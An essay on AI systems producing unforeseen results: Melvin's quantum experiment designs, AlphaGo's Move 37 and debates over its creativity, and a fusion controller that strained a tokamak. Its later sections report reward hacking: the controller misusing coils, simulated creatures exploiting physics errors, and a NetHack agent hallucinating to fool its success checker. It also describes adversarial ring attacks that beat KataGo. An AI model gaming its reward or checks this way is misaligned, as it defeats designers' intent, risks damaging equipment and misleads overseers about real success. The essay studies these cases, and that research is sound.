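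## Melvin: a physics experiment its programmer thought impossible

In March 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student of the physicist Anton Zeilinger in Vienna, set his program Melvin to look for new experiments with entangled photons. Photons are particles of light, and they are entangled if measurements on them agree in ways that no separate description of each photon can explain. Krenn thought he knew a firm limit on what Melvin could find, but when he came back a week later, it had found an experiment that exceeded that limit.

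### How Melvin assembled an experiment

Physicists had mostly designed quantum experiments by intuition. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes a program, Melvin, that assembles them at random and tests the results.

To entangle several photons, Melvin starts with two crystals on a virtual table. A laser shining through such a crystal occasionally produces a pair of entangled photons, so the two crystals can produce four photons on four paths. The program places elements from a toolbox at random in these paths or in two empty ones. The toolbox contains beam splitters, mirrors, prisms, holograms that change the twist of a photon's wave, and a device that separates even twists from odd ones. About 10^15 arrangements are possible.

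A simulator then calculates what would reach the detectors. It represents the light as an algebraic expression and each element as a rule for replacing symbols in that expression. For example, a hologram that adds 2 turns a photon with twist 1 into one with twist 3. The simulator keeps only the cases in which each of four detectors receives one photon. One photon acts as a trigger, signalling that the other three are in the right state.

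Melvin tests whether those three are all entangled, and whether they are maximally so. If they fail, it discards the arrangement and starts again. If they pass, it removes any elements that make no difference and reports the experiment. As in Turing's puzzle about digits, a failed arrangement gives no information about where to look next. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes Melvin as "heavily based on random search".

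Melvin could also save a useful set-up to its toolbox and later reuse it as a single element. Krenn and colleagues measured how much this helped in another task, the search for devices that move a photon through a closed cycle of states, such as 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. Without the saved set-ups, Melvin found no cycles of three or eight states in 250 hours of computing. With them, it found three-state cycles in about 90 minutes on average and eight-state cycles in about three and a half hours.

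### Three times three, and a tenth

The dimension of entanglement is, roughly, the number of alternatives the photons share. Krenn explains it with colours in an account he gave to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) for *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour. In two-dimensional entanglement, both photons of a pair are red or both are green. Three-dimensional entanglement adds blue. (Melvin's photons actually differed in twist.)

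If each crystal makes one three-dimensional pair, there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. Most of Melvin's experiments worked by removing some of these. One was the first practical design for a three-dimensional Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger (GHZ) state of three photons, in which all three are red, all are green or all are blue. Its sorting device leaves five of the nine combinations. A hologram and a beam splitter make one of those cancel out, and the trigger rejects another, which leaves three. According to *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020), the search took about five hours on one processor core, and experimenters demonstrated the state more than three years later.

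Krenn assumed that no rearrangement of the photons could give more than nine dimensions. Melvin reported ten.

He had left out the cases in which both pairs come from the same crystal. In the ten-dimensional experiment, the detectors cannot show whether each crystal produced one pair or one crystal produced both. In quantum mechanics, alternatives that nothing can distinguish exist together in a superposition, so the cases he left out add to the possibilities. There are nine combinations with one pair from each crystal, six with both pairs from the first and six with both from the second, for a total of 21. An experiment still has to deliver one photon to each detector, but it is no longer limited to nine combinations.

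The simulator already included these cases. Krenn and colleagues write its starting state as the square of a sum over both crystals, and multiplying that out produces the cases where one crystal fires twice as well as those where each fires once. Krenn had programmed the physics that made it possible to exceed his own limit, but had not seen what followed from it. Avida's researchers had likewise overlooked what their own copying loop allowed. The code and random seed determined the ten-dimensional experiment, though Krenn had asked for complex entanglement and had not written that experiment into the program.

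Physicists usually consider double firings a nuisance. In a run of about 150 hours, Melvin found 51 experiments. In 50 of them, one photon path meets no other path before its detector. That detector then receives either two photons or none, which removes the double firings.

The evidence about what Krenn expected is not fully consistent. His figure of nine comes from an account published 12 years after the run. The 2015 paper lists no state above eight dimensions for crystals that supply three alternatives each, and its ten-dimensional states need at least five. With five alternatives, Krenn's reasoning would have allowed 25 dimensions, so ten would not have been surprising. However, an appendix to *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) describes a ten-dimensional state from crystals with three alternatives, explains it by double firings, and reports that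 it was unexpected. The 2015 list may have left that experiment out.

### The technique from 1991

After a few days of discussion with Zeilinger, Krenn found that Melvin had reused a technique from a 1991 experiment by Zou, Wang and Mandel. They had lined up two crystals so that one photon path from the first coincided with one from the second. Nobody could tell which crystal had produced a photon in the shared path, so its partner was in a superposition of two other paths. The idea had come from another physicist, Zhe-Yu Ou.

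Krenn had not known about this work, but Zeilinger had co-authored related experiments published in 1994 and 2014. The 2015 paper on Melvin cites the 1991 experiment, but only as an example of a phenomenon physicists might use the program to study. It does not connect the experiment with Melvin's results, so the authors may have taken longer to see the experiment's full importance than Krenn's story suggests.

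They used the program to find out which part of the strange experiment mattered. First they let it overlap the paths from several crystals and removed the beam splitters, and it still found high-dimensional entanglement. Then they restricted it to two dimensions and removed the trigger. It found a solution again, this time simple enough for them to see the principle.

A setup with four paths, a, b, c and d, and four crystals illustrates that principle. Two crystals produce horizontally polarised pairs, one in paths a and c and the other in b and d. The other two produce vertically polarised pairs, one in a and b and the other in c and d. Only two pairs appear at a time. If they come from the a–c and c–d crystals, path c gets two photons and path b gets none. Every path gets exactly one photon only if both horizontal crystals or both vertical crystals produce the pairs. Because nothing shows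 which happened, the four photons are in a superposition of all horizontal and all vertical, which is a GHZ state, even though no crystal had to produce an entangled pair.

Krenn and colleagues extended this by hand to more photons and more dimensions. They calculated that their method would produce the three-dimensional, three-photon GHZ state much more efficiently than the design Melvin had found. They also noticed that a common laboratory source of entangled pairs, which uses two crystals in a row, was a special case of their method. Physicists had been using a simple version of the idea without realising how widely it applied. *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity* (2021), a review of the field, is subtitled "The awakening of a sleeping beauty". A "sleeping beauty" is scientific work that people ignore for years before taking it up.

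### A link with graph theory

While studying the results, the researchers counted the ways of combining photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240 for one, two, three and four sources. They looked these numbers up in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database mathematicians use to identify such lists, and found an exact match from graph theory.

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. A perfect matching is a set of these lines that touches every point exactly once. If four points a, b, c and d are all connected to one another, there are six lines and three perfect matchings: ab with cd, ac with bd, and ad with bc. Together these use each line once, and this is the only way to divide the lines into perfect matchings. With six fully connected points there are 6 ways, and with eight there are 6,240.

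In *Quantum Experiments and Graphs*, Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger (2017) turned the match into a general translation from experiments to graphs. Each photon path becomes a point and each crystal becomes a line. Each way of getting one photon in every path becomes a perfect matching and contributes one term to the quantum state.

The translation exposed a mistake in the earlier paper, which had claimed that the method could give six photons a five-dimensional GHZ state. Even three dimensions are too many for six photons. The obvious design has three layers of three crystals, and each layer provides one perfect matching. But one crystal from each layer can also combine to form a fourth matching, which adds an unwanted term to the state. Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger used an answer that I. Bogdanov had posted on the mathematics website MathOverflow to show that beyond four photons the basic scheme gives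 only two-dimensional GHZ states. They, not the program, had made the earlier error while generalising by hand.

Laboratories have since tested some of these ideas. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reports one test by a team that included Zeilinger, and Dharna and colleagues cite three experiments from 2023 in which other researchers observed effects predicted from the graphs. The link also led to a new mathematical problem, the Krenn–Gu conjecture, and *Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs* (2026) cites a proof for graphs with four points.

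### Who had the idea?

Krenn and his colleagues supplied the question, the toolbox and the test for entanglement. Some of the building blocks were themselves clever inventions. The sorting device, which Leach and colleagues had published in 2002, made the search for the GHZ state about 25 times faster. Melvin had no outside examples, although the set-ups it saved did a similar job. The computer carried out the search, and the authors of *Entanglement by Path Identity* thank Melvin in their acknowledgements "for investigating 100 million quantum optical experiments". (They did not list it as an author.)

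Recognising what the search had found took much more work than in the other cases so far. Somebody had to notice that ten was odd, explain it, connect it with the 1991 experiment, and see that it was an instance of something general. *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014) quotes the researcher de la Maza's worry that a discovery program's greatest discovery might go "not noticed" because no human could recognise it. That could easily have happened here, since ten stood out only because Krenn expected no more than nine. A user without that expectation might have overlooked it.

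Pek van Andel, who studies serendipity, thinks the most a programmer can do is have the computer alert its user when something unforeseen happens. Krenn could have done this by programming Melvin to flag any result that exceeded his limit. That would have automated noticing the result but not explaining it, which took days of discussion and further runs. Corneli and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that programs could eventually detect, evaluate and use such findings without help.

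Krenn has said that "none of the co-authors invented the theoretical idea of the paper" and that they just analysed what the computer had shown them. In 2016, however, they had written that they discovered the technique by analysing the program's output.

Krenn is right that the search produced the first example of the technique in this kind of entanglement. Melvin had no papers to copy from, unlike a language model that produces a known proof, and Krenn says nobody had connected Mandel's technique with entanglement before. But overlapping the paths was not a new idea, and Ou, Zou, Wang and Mandel deserve credit for it.

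But Krenn's statement is too modest about the authors' contribution. Melvin produced one arrangement of optical parts and the state it would create. The principle that covers many photons, dimensions and arrangements emerged only after people worked out why that one succeeded. If "the theoretical idea of the paper" means the general method, the authors invented much of it, starting from the program's example.

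### Later designs from Krenn's group

The next program, Theseus, used the graph theory that people had found in Melvin's results. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Quantum Technologies* (2022), a graph with adjustable weights on its lines can represent any of these experiments. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the result, so Theseus can improve a design gradually, whereas Melvin had to assemble another at random. Theseus's building blocks came partly from Melvin's search and largely from the people who interpreted it. A later version, PyTheus, produced the designs for a 2023 paper whose title refers to the "digital discovery" of 100 experiments.

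Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger had proposed a scale for crediting such programs. A program is in Class 0 if it has only rediscovered known solutions and in Class I if it has solved an open problem. It moves to Class II if experimenters have demonstrated its solutions or if it has inspired a new scientific concept, and to Class III if both are true. They put Melvin in Class III. "Inspired" is a well-chosen word because it credits the program with prompting an idea without implying that the program understood it. However, the scale measures usefulness to scientists, so a program could reach Class III even if people had done most of the thinking.

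In 2025, Krenn and the physicists Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space. The designs exist only in simulation, so the evidence that they would work is weaker than for the GHZ experiment, which physicists have carried out in a laboratory.

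## AlphaGo's Move 37 and whether it was creative

Melvin had no outside examples to learn from, but AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, first learned the board game Go from millions of positions in human games. It then learned from games against versions of itself. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and its 37th move in the second game broke a convention that Go players learn as children. Lee said the move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. It is hard to tell how much of the move came from people, but DeepMind's next program, which used no human games, provides some evidence.

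### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There are about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible games.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The version that played Lee worked similarly. The 2015 version's first neural network estimated how likely a strong human player was to make each possible move. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it picked the human's move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. They then made a copy and improved it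 by self-play, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

Another network estimated who would win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same outcome. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They therefore trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the two errors became almost equal, at about 0.23. The network learned most of the features it used to judge a position, whereas Samuel had to write those for his checkers program himself.

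During a game, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P/(1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that used the move, P is the probability from the human-trained network, and N is the number of times AlphaGo has already tried the move. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the second network's estimate with the result of a fast, crude play-out to the end of the game. It used this score to update Q for every move that led to the position. When its time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

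A simplified example shows how this could favour a move to which the human-trained network gave a very low probability. Suppose there are only two moves, the usual one with P = 0.9999 and an odd one with P = 0.0001. The usual move keeps averaging 0, which means an even game, and the odd move also counts as 0 until AlphaGo tries it. AlphaGo first tries the odd move when 0.0001 exceeds 0.9999/(1 + N), which takes about 10,000 simulations. If the odd move then averages +0.1, AlphaGo keeps trying it, because that advantage is larger than the difference between the bonuses. After about 20,000 simulations, AlphaGo has tried the odd move more often than the usual one, so it plays the odd move.

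The human-trained network influenced which moves AlphaGo searched first, but AlphaGo could still choose a move the network rated unlikely if the search produced enough good results for it. Silver and colleagues found that this network guided the search better than a stronger copy trained further through self-play. They suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the copy concentrated on the single best one.

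### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

Move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, says that players learn to play it only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which by conventional reasoning gives the opponent too much territory along the edge.

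Silver recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who had worked on AlphaGo, was watching in DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the match. Baker knew both Go and AlphaGo well, but the move surprised him, and he said he would not expect to see it in a human game. They spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. Lanctot wrote this account years later, but the commentators on the live broadcast were also surprised, so there is little doubt that the move was unforeseen.

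After the match, Google announced that there had been a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing Move 37. At least 325 of the board's 361 points were still empty, so someone choosing an empty point at random would have been up to about 30 times as likely to play there. The figure is a network's estimate, not a count of what players had done in similar positions. The network predicted the human move correctly 57% of the time and could easily be wrong about one this rare. Its estimate also does not measure how good the move was, since it rated plenty of terrible moves as unlikely too. Google Arts & Culture quotes a comment that no experienced player would ever have played the move, which is a stronger claim than the number supports.

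It is also unclear how much Move 37 contributed to AlphaGo's victory. Silver says it made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a log of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, reports that the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed Lee's loss on mistakes he made late in the game, when he was short of time. Both explanations may be right, because Move 37 could have given AlphaGo an advantage that Lee might have overcome without those mistakes.

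Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move himself, move 78, and Google also put the odds of that move being played at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move. Its search may have spent too little time on Lee's move because the network gave it such a low probability. If so, AlphaGo lost the game because of the same bias against unlikely moves that it had overcome in the second game. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

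### AlphaGo Zero and the corner sequences

To find out whether a program needed human examples at all, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained AlphaGo Zero from random play. It had one network, which produced both a probability for each move and an estimate of the winner. In self-play it ran 1,600 simulations per move, and these usually led to a better choice than the network would have made alone. The researchers then adjusted the network to reduce

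(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

along with a penalty for large weights. Here v is the predicted result and z the actual one, p is the network's probability for a move, and π is the probability the search gave it. The first term gets smaller as the predictions of the winner improve, and the second as the network's choices come closer to those of the search. A better network then made the next search stronger.

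AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had learned from human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

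The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. This network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy different in kind from human play.

The standard corner sequences, or *joseki*, which people have refined over centuries, provide more direct evidence. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues show when five of them first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games. Ten hours into training, the program most often played a weak corner sequence. At 47 hours, it most often played the three-three invasion, in which a player takes the point three lines from each edge, underneath an opponent's stone. Professionals played this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later played a previously unknown variation more often. Silver has since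 said that the program found all the human joseki over 40 days before discarding some, a broader claim than the paper's five examples from the three-day run can support.

AlphaGo Zero's progress differed from the human history of Go. It learned "ladders", a chase across the board that beginners learn early, surprisingly late in its training. The joseki (standard corner sequences) it rediscovered probably reflect the game itself, since it had no way to copy them, while those it later dropped may owe more to human habit.

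A program can therefore find new and effective moves in Go without any human examples. This doesn't prove that human examples played no part in Move 37, because the earlier AlphaGo had learned from them. Its human-trained network gave the move a low probability, however, so the search chose it despite what the network had learned from those examples. The examples may still have helped indirectly, since the network that evaluated positions learned from games of self-play by a program that had first been trained to imitate people.

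DeepMind built AlphaGo to win games and did not program it to play Move 37, a shoulder hit, which was available to it only as any other legal move was. The code and training did not fully determine the move, because AlphaGo ran its simulations in parallel on many processors. Small differences in timing could change the order of the simulations and occasionally the final choice.

Google called AlphaGo "really a human achievement" after the match. That is a fair description of the program, since its designers supplied the question, the objective, the networks and the search procedure, and thousands of Go players supplied examples. But nobody at DeepMind had thought of Move 37, and the people who recognised its importance were mostly Go players.

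### What players learned from the programs

Professionals soon began copying the programs' openings. In October 2017, Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* reported that professionals were trying the three-three invasion in tournaments at stages of the game where experts had recently thought it unwise. They were not yet winning consistently with it, perhaps because they did not know how to follow it up.

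Minkyu Shin and colleagues looked for a longer-term effect in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They compared more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman Go program would have played. For example, if the program estimated a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the player's, the player had lost three percentage points. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Moves not found in earlier records also became more common, and they were more often associated with good decisions than before.

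The timing suggests that people learned from the programs, but the study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw them. It also can't isolate the effect of Move 37, because players could soon practise at home with free programs stronger than any human. Because a program rated the moves, players who only memorised the moves that programs usually choose would appear to improve. That would still be a kind of learning, but Shin and colleagues think the programs' innovations also prompted players to develop new ideas.

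Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind tried to teach people chess concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess by self-play. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that might represent concepts, and kept those that they could teach to a weaker version of the network and that human games did not capture well. Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. With only four participants and no control group, practice might account for some of the gain, but the study suggests that experts can learn such concepts from examples without a verbal explanation.

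### How amateurs can beat superhuman programs

Brilliant moves don't show that a program understands Go in general. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available Go program. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it.

The most effective strategy of a program trained to beat the Go program KataGo was to lure it into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Other Go programs that had learned by self-play had the same weakness.

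In 2024, several of the same researchers tested three defences. They trained KataGo on positions of this kind, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced its neural network with a different type. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each defended program, usually with another version of the ring.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo for outsiders to attack, but KataGo, a different program, learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Most human players would notice that a huge ring of their stones was in trouble, whereas KataGo can miss this. Self-play gives a program little practice with mistakes that its opponent, a copy of itself, does not exploit. A program's best move is therefore poor evidence of how it will play in positions unlike those it trained on.

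### Was the move creative?

Psychologists often use what Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called the standard definition of creativity, which requires only that something be original and effective. By this definition, Move 37 was creative. The idea of making a shoulder hit on the fifth line in that kind of position was original. Nearly every move this far into a Go game is original in a trivial sense, because nearly every position is new. The evidence that Move 37 was effective is less direct, but the professionals who studied it came to regard it as a good move, and Silver says that it is now part of Go knowledge.

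Under the standard definition, whether a move is creative does not depend on how it came about. If a beginner had placed a stone on that point by accident, the move would have been just as original and effective. Most people would hesitate to call the beginner creative, which suggests that the definition is adequate for judging moves but lacks something needed to judge players.

The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from those that are new in history. As far as anyone knows, Move 37 was new in history. Boden also described three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules, and transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously unthinkable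 ideas become possible.

Move 37 was exploratory if the relevant rules are those of Go, which AlphaGo never broke. If the relevant rules are the conventions of good play, the move was transformational for Go players but not for AlphaGo. It led players to reconsider what they had treated as a firm principle. AlphaGo was never bound by that principle, so it could consider a fifth-line shoulder hit from the start, and playing one did not change its search space.

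Under the Lovelace Test of Bringsjord and colleagues, a machine fails if its designers can explain its output. The test gives no clear result for Move 37. AlphaGo's designers could show that the search selected the move because its simulations went well, but they could not explain in a Go player's terms why the network rated the resulting positions highly. If that is enough for AlphaGo to pass, many badly behaved neural networks would pass too. Being hard to explain is a strange criterion for creativity, since a human player's clever move is no less clever once the player explains it.

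Berys Gaut, a philosopher at St Andrews, holds that creativity is a capacity of agents, and that a creative act must be purposeful and show some understanding, judgment and ability to evaluate the work. Luck and mechanical search therefore do not qualify, and on this account AlphaGo was not creative. Its defenders could reply that its search was not mechanical like trying every combination of a lock, because a learned evaluation guided it towards promising moves. That is a reasonable point about evaluation, but it doesn't establish understanding. The success of the ring attack against similar programs suggests that their ability to tell which stones are safe is less general than a person's.

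Marta Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, asked whether AlphaGo would count as a creative problem-solver by the standards that comparative psychologists apply to animals. She argued that its tree search resembles imagining and comparing scenarios before acting, which psychologists treat as an important part of insight. But she also argued that an insightful animal can apply what it knows about one kind of problem to quite different ones, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go. AlphaZero's training method works for several games, but a network trained this way on chess still cannot play Go.

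Zeng sets ten requirements for a genuinely creative machine, including identifying what is wrong with a situation, observing the consequences of an intervention, revising which parts of the environment matter, and taking human values into account. AlphaGo met some of these within the game, since it represented the board and was adjusted in training according to the results of its play. But it could not redefine the problem, and Zeng holds that creation "cannot proceed by simple optimization within a predefined space". This standard rules out AlphaGo, but it would also make it hard to call much human play creative, because the board, the rules and the aim of Go are fixed for everyone.

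Accounts of creativity based on the product alone support calling AlphaGo creative, while those that also consider the process mostly count against it. Calling the move creative is easier to defend than calling AlphaGo a creative agent. Lee drew the stronger conclusion, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. He had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but after seeing the move he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

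Delacroix's view that originality requires an attempt to challenge shared expectations would exclude Move 37, and may also exclude Lee's own 78th move, which few people doubt was creative. AlphaGo had a network that predicted human moves, and it put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. But AlphaGo used those predictions only to decide which moves to examine first, and had no aim of defying anyone's expectations. Although a great player looking for a way out of a losing position seems to fit Delacroix's view, Lee told reporters afterwards that his move was the only one he could see. If his answer was accurate, he was not trying to defy expectations either.

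## A fusion controller that used the wrong coils, and who answers for such results

AlphaGo's unusual moves could at worst lose it a game. In Lausanne, a program trained by reinforcement learning controlled an experimental fusion machine. An early version kept the machine working in a way that astonished the physicists who ran it, but they asked the program's designers not to let it use that method again because they feared it would eventually break the machine.

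### One network for 19 coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber for nuclear fusion research. Inside it, a magnetic field holds plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. Without constant correction, the plasma would touch the wall, lose its energy and damage the vessel. The Swiss Plasma Center's tokamak, TCV, controls the plasma with 19 magnetic coils around a vessel 1.5 metres high.

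Engineers usually calculate in advance the coil currents that a particular plasma shape needs. They then design separate controllers that correct the plasma's position, current and shape without interfering with one another, and they have to redo much of this work for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with a single neural network that used about 90 magnetic measurements to set the voltage of all 19 coils, 10,000 times a second.

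The reward combined several goals, such as a target current and a target outline for the plasma. The program converted the error on each goal into a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores, giving extra weight to the worst one. One method was a geometric mean. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, this is the cube root of 0.081, or about 0.43. Raising one of the good scores to 1 increases the mean only to 0.45, but raising the bad score by the same amount, to 0.2, increases it to 0.55. The reward also included a large penalty for exceeding certain limits, such as the maximum current in a coil. Degrave and colleagues wrote that a good reward is "minimally specified", because this gives the learning algorithm as much freedom as possible in how it reaches the goal.

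The team trained the controller in a simulator because experiments on TCV last only a second or two and the team could run few of them. The simulator calculated the currents in the coils and the response of the plasma. Five thousand copies ran in parallel, usually for one to three days. The plasma's pressure and electrical resistance varied from run to run because nobody could know their exact values in the real machine.

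The researchers then ran the trained network on TCV without adjusting it further. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over control after less than a tenth of a second. In the basic test, the network stretched the plasma, moved it 10 centimetres and changed its current. Its typical error was 0.75 centimetres in shape and 620 amperes in current, compared with targets of 2 centimetres and 5,000 amperes. In another test, it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues thought that existing methods could probably do this too, but only with a lot of work. In slides on the project, *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tracey (2023) reports that the move to the real machine "mostly just worked", though the team had to improve the simulator and revise the reward first.

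### Coils meant for another purpose

Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders at DeepMind, described an earlier controller in a 2023 interview on the podcast TalkRL. It was the first to keep the plasma stable for two seconds on the real machine. The Swiss physicists, who had spent years on their own control system and had doubted that a neural network could match it, were awed by the results. They then found that the controller was using coils meant for something else, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine.

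Riedmiller said that a human engineer would never have used the coils that way, because engineers knew it was a bad idea mechanically. The controller did not have this knowledge built in, he explained, "because we didn't know as the designers". He also said that the episode gave the physicists a new insight.

Accounts of the fix differ slightly. Riedmiller said that his team added a constraint on using the coils "in that way", after which the controller found another method. According to Dharna and colleagues, the team removed the controller's access to the coils. The controllers in the 2022 paper commanded all 19 coils, which fits Riedmiller's version better, unless the team later restored access.

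Whether the controller made a discovery or found a loophole depends on what the team wanted from it. If they only wanted to hold a plasma steady for two seconds, it did so by a method that was new to experts. The method also risked damaging the machine, which everyone involved surely wanted to keep working, but nobody had included mechanical strain in the reward. On a sturdier machine, the same voltages would have counted only as a discovery.

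The designers had therefore asked for the strategy, in the sense that it met the objective as written, and they had made it possible by giving the controller those coils, but nobody had programmed it in. The constraint was missing because the people who wrote the reward did not know about the strain, and the physicists, who did know, did not think to mention it.

Lehman and colleagues report similar omissions. Experts rarely think to rule out solutions they would never consider themselves. One evolutionary search designed a set of lenses that easily outperformed two published families of designs and met every formal requirement, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. Another looked for arrangements of underground rock that would explain the echoes from controlled explosions. Its results scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest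 experience of seismic data could accept them.

A longer list of constraints would prevent some of these results, but it could also prevent useful ones. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded a controller only for maintaining the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma less elongated, which removed the instability it would otherwise have had to correct. Their controllers also combined groups of coils that conventional designs keep separate. The researchers had specified neither solution, and they presented both as promising. Leaving such choices open had also allowed the earlier controller to strain the machine.

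### Falling over and hallucinating

Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which fell over instead of walking, are an easier case. Some turned somersaults to keep moving. Sims stopped rewarding the falls by giving each creature time to collapse before he started measuring its speed. When he evolved swimmers, some twitched small body parts very quickly and gained free energy from an error in the simulator's arithmetic.

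Dharna and colleagues describe a stranger case from NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon. Martin Klissarov and his colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. They supplemented the usual reward with one based on a language model's judgment of what looked like progress. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, far better than earlier methods.

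In fact, the agent was staying on the first level and hunting for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one made it hallucinate, so the monsters on the screen kept changing into other characters. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted it as the Oracle. Earlier agents could have done the same but had never found the trick. The researchers suspected that the extra reward had made their agent better at exploring, and so more likely to find rare features of the game.

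The NetHack evaluator wrongly counted the agent as having reached the Oracle. The fusion controller's reward scored the plasma correctly but left out a drawback of the controller's strategy. The physicists could therefore learn something from that strategy even though they banned it, whereas the mold-eating agent had learned nothing useful about reaching the Oracle.

### What collections of surprises can show

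In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection of 32 stories, with 26 cases from machine learning more widely. Sixteen were new first-hand accounts, and the rest came from interviews, papers and other public sources. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, because they wanted surprises that arose while researchers were trying to do something else.

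A single well-documented case, however the editors found it, refutes the claim that an optimisation program can never do anything its designers thought impossible. The collections also show that the problem is not confined to one method, since their cases include game-playing agents, image generators, language models and evolved circuits that acted as radios.

Separate projects produced similar exploits. Evolutionary search produced a six-legged robot that flipped over and moved without using its feet. Years later, Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed a rule that ended a simulated humanoid's run when its body dropped too low. Their reinforcement learning program then produced a gait in which the humanoid lay down and pushed itself along with its hips. The team had assumed that a gait with almost no foot contact was impossible.

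Like the first collection, the sequel cannot show how often such surprises happen, although Dharna and colleagues say it demonstrates that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". Surprise would be an ordinary hazard if the 26 cases came from a thousand experiments, but a curiosity if they came from ten million. The sample is also selective, because someone had to notice each surprise, remember it and think it worth telling before the editors chose which to include.

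Some of these filters make the problem look smaller than it is. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers often fix an exploit without reporting it, and exploits that go unnoticed are never reported. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the collections suggest. To estimate it, researchers would have to choose a set of tasks in advance, run several methods on all of them, and inspect every high-scoring result, including those that looked normal.

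The two collections are not fully independent either. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both, and the second retells some stories from the first. Details also change in the retelling. Besides describing the remedy for the coils differently, Dharna and colleagues credit Riedmiller with a remark about reinforcement learning "exploiting everything it can". In the TalkRL transcript, the remark seems to come from the interviewer, since the next speaker answers "Exactly" and continues the account of the project. This gives little reason to doubt that the episode happened, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of any of the stories.

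### Matthias's responsibility gap

Riedmiller reports no damage to the machine. If a coil had broken, it would have been hard to say whose fault it was. The designers wrote the reward without knowing about the strain, the physicists knew about it but did not choose the strategy, and the controller could not be held responsible.

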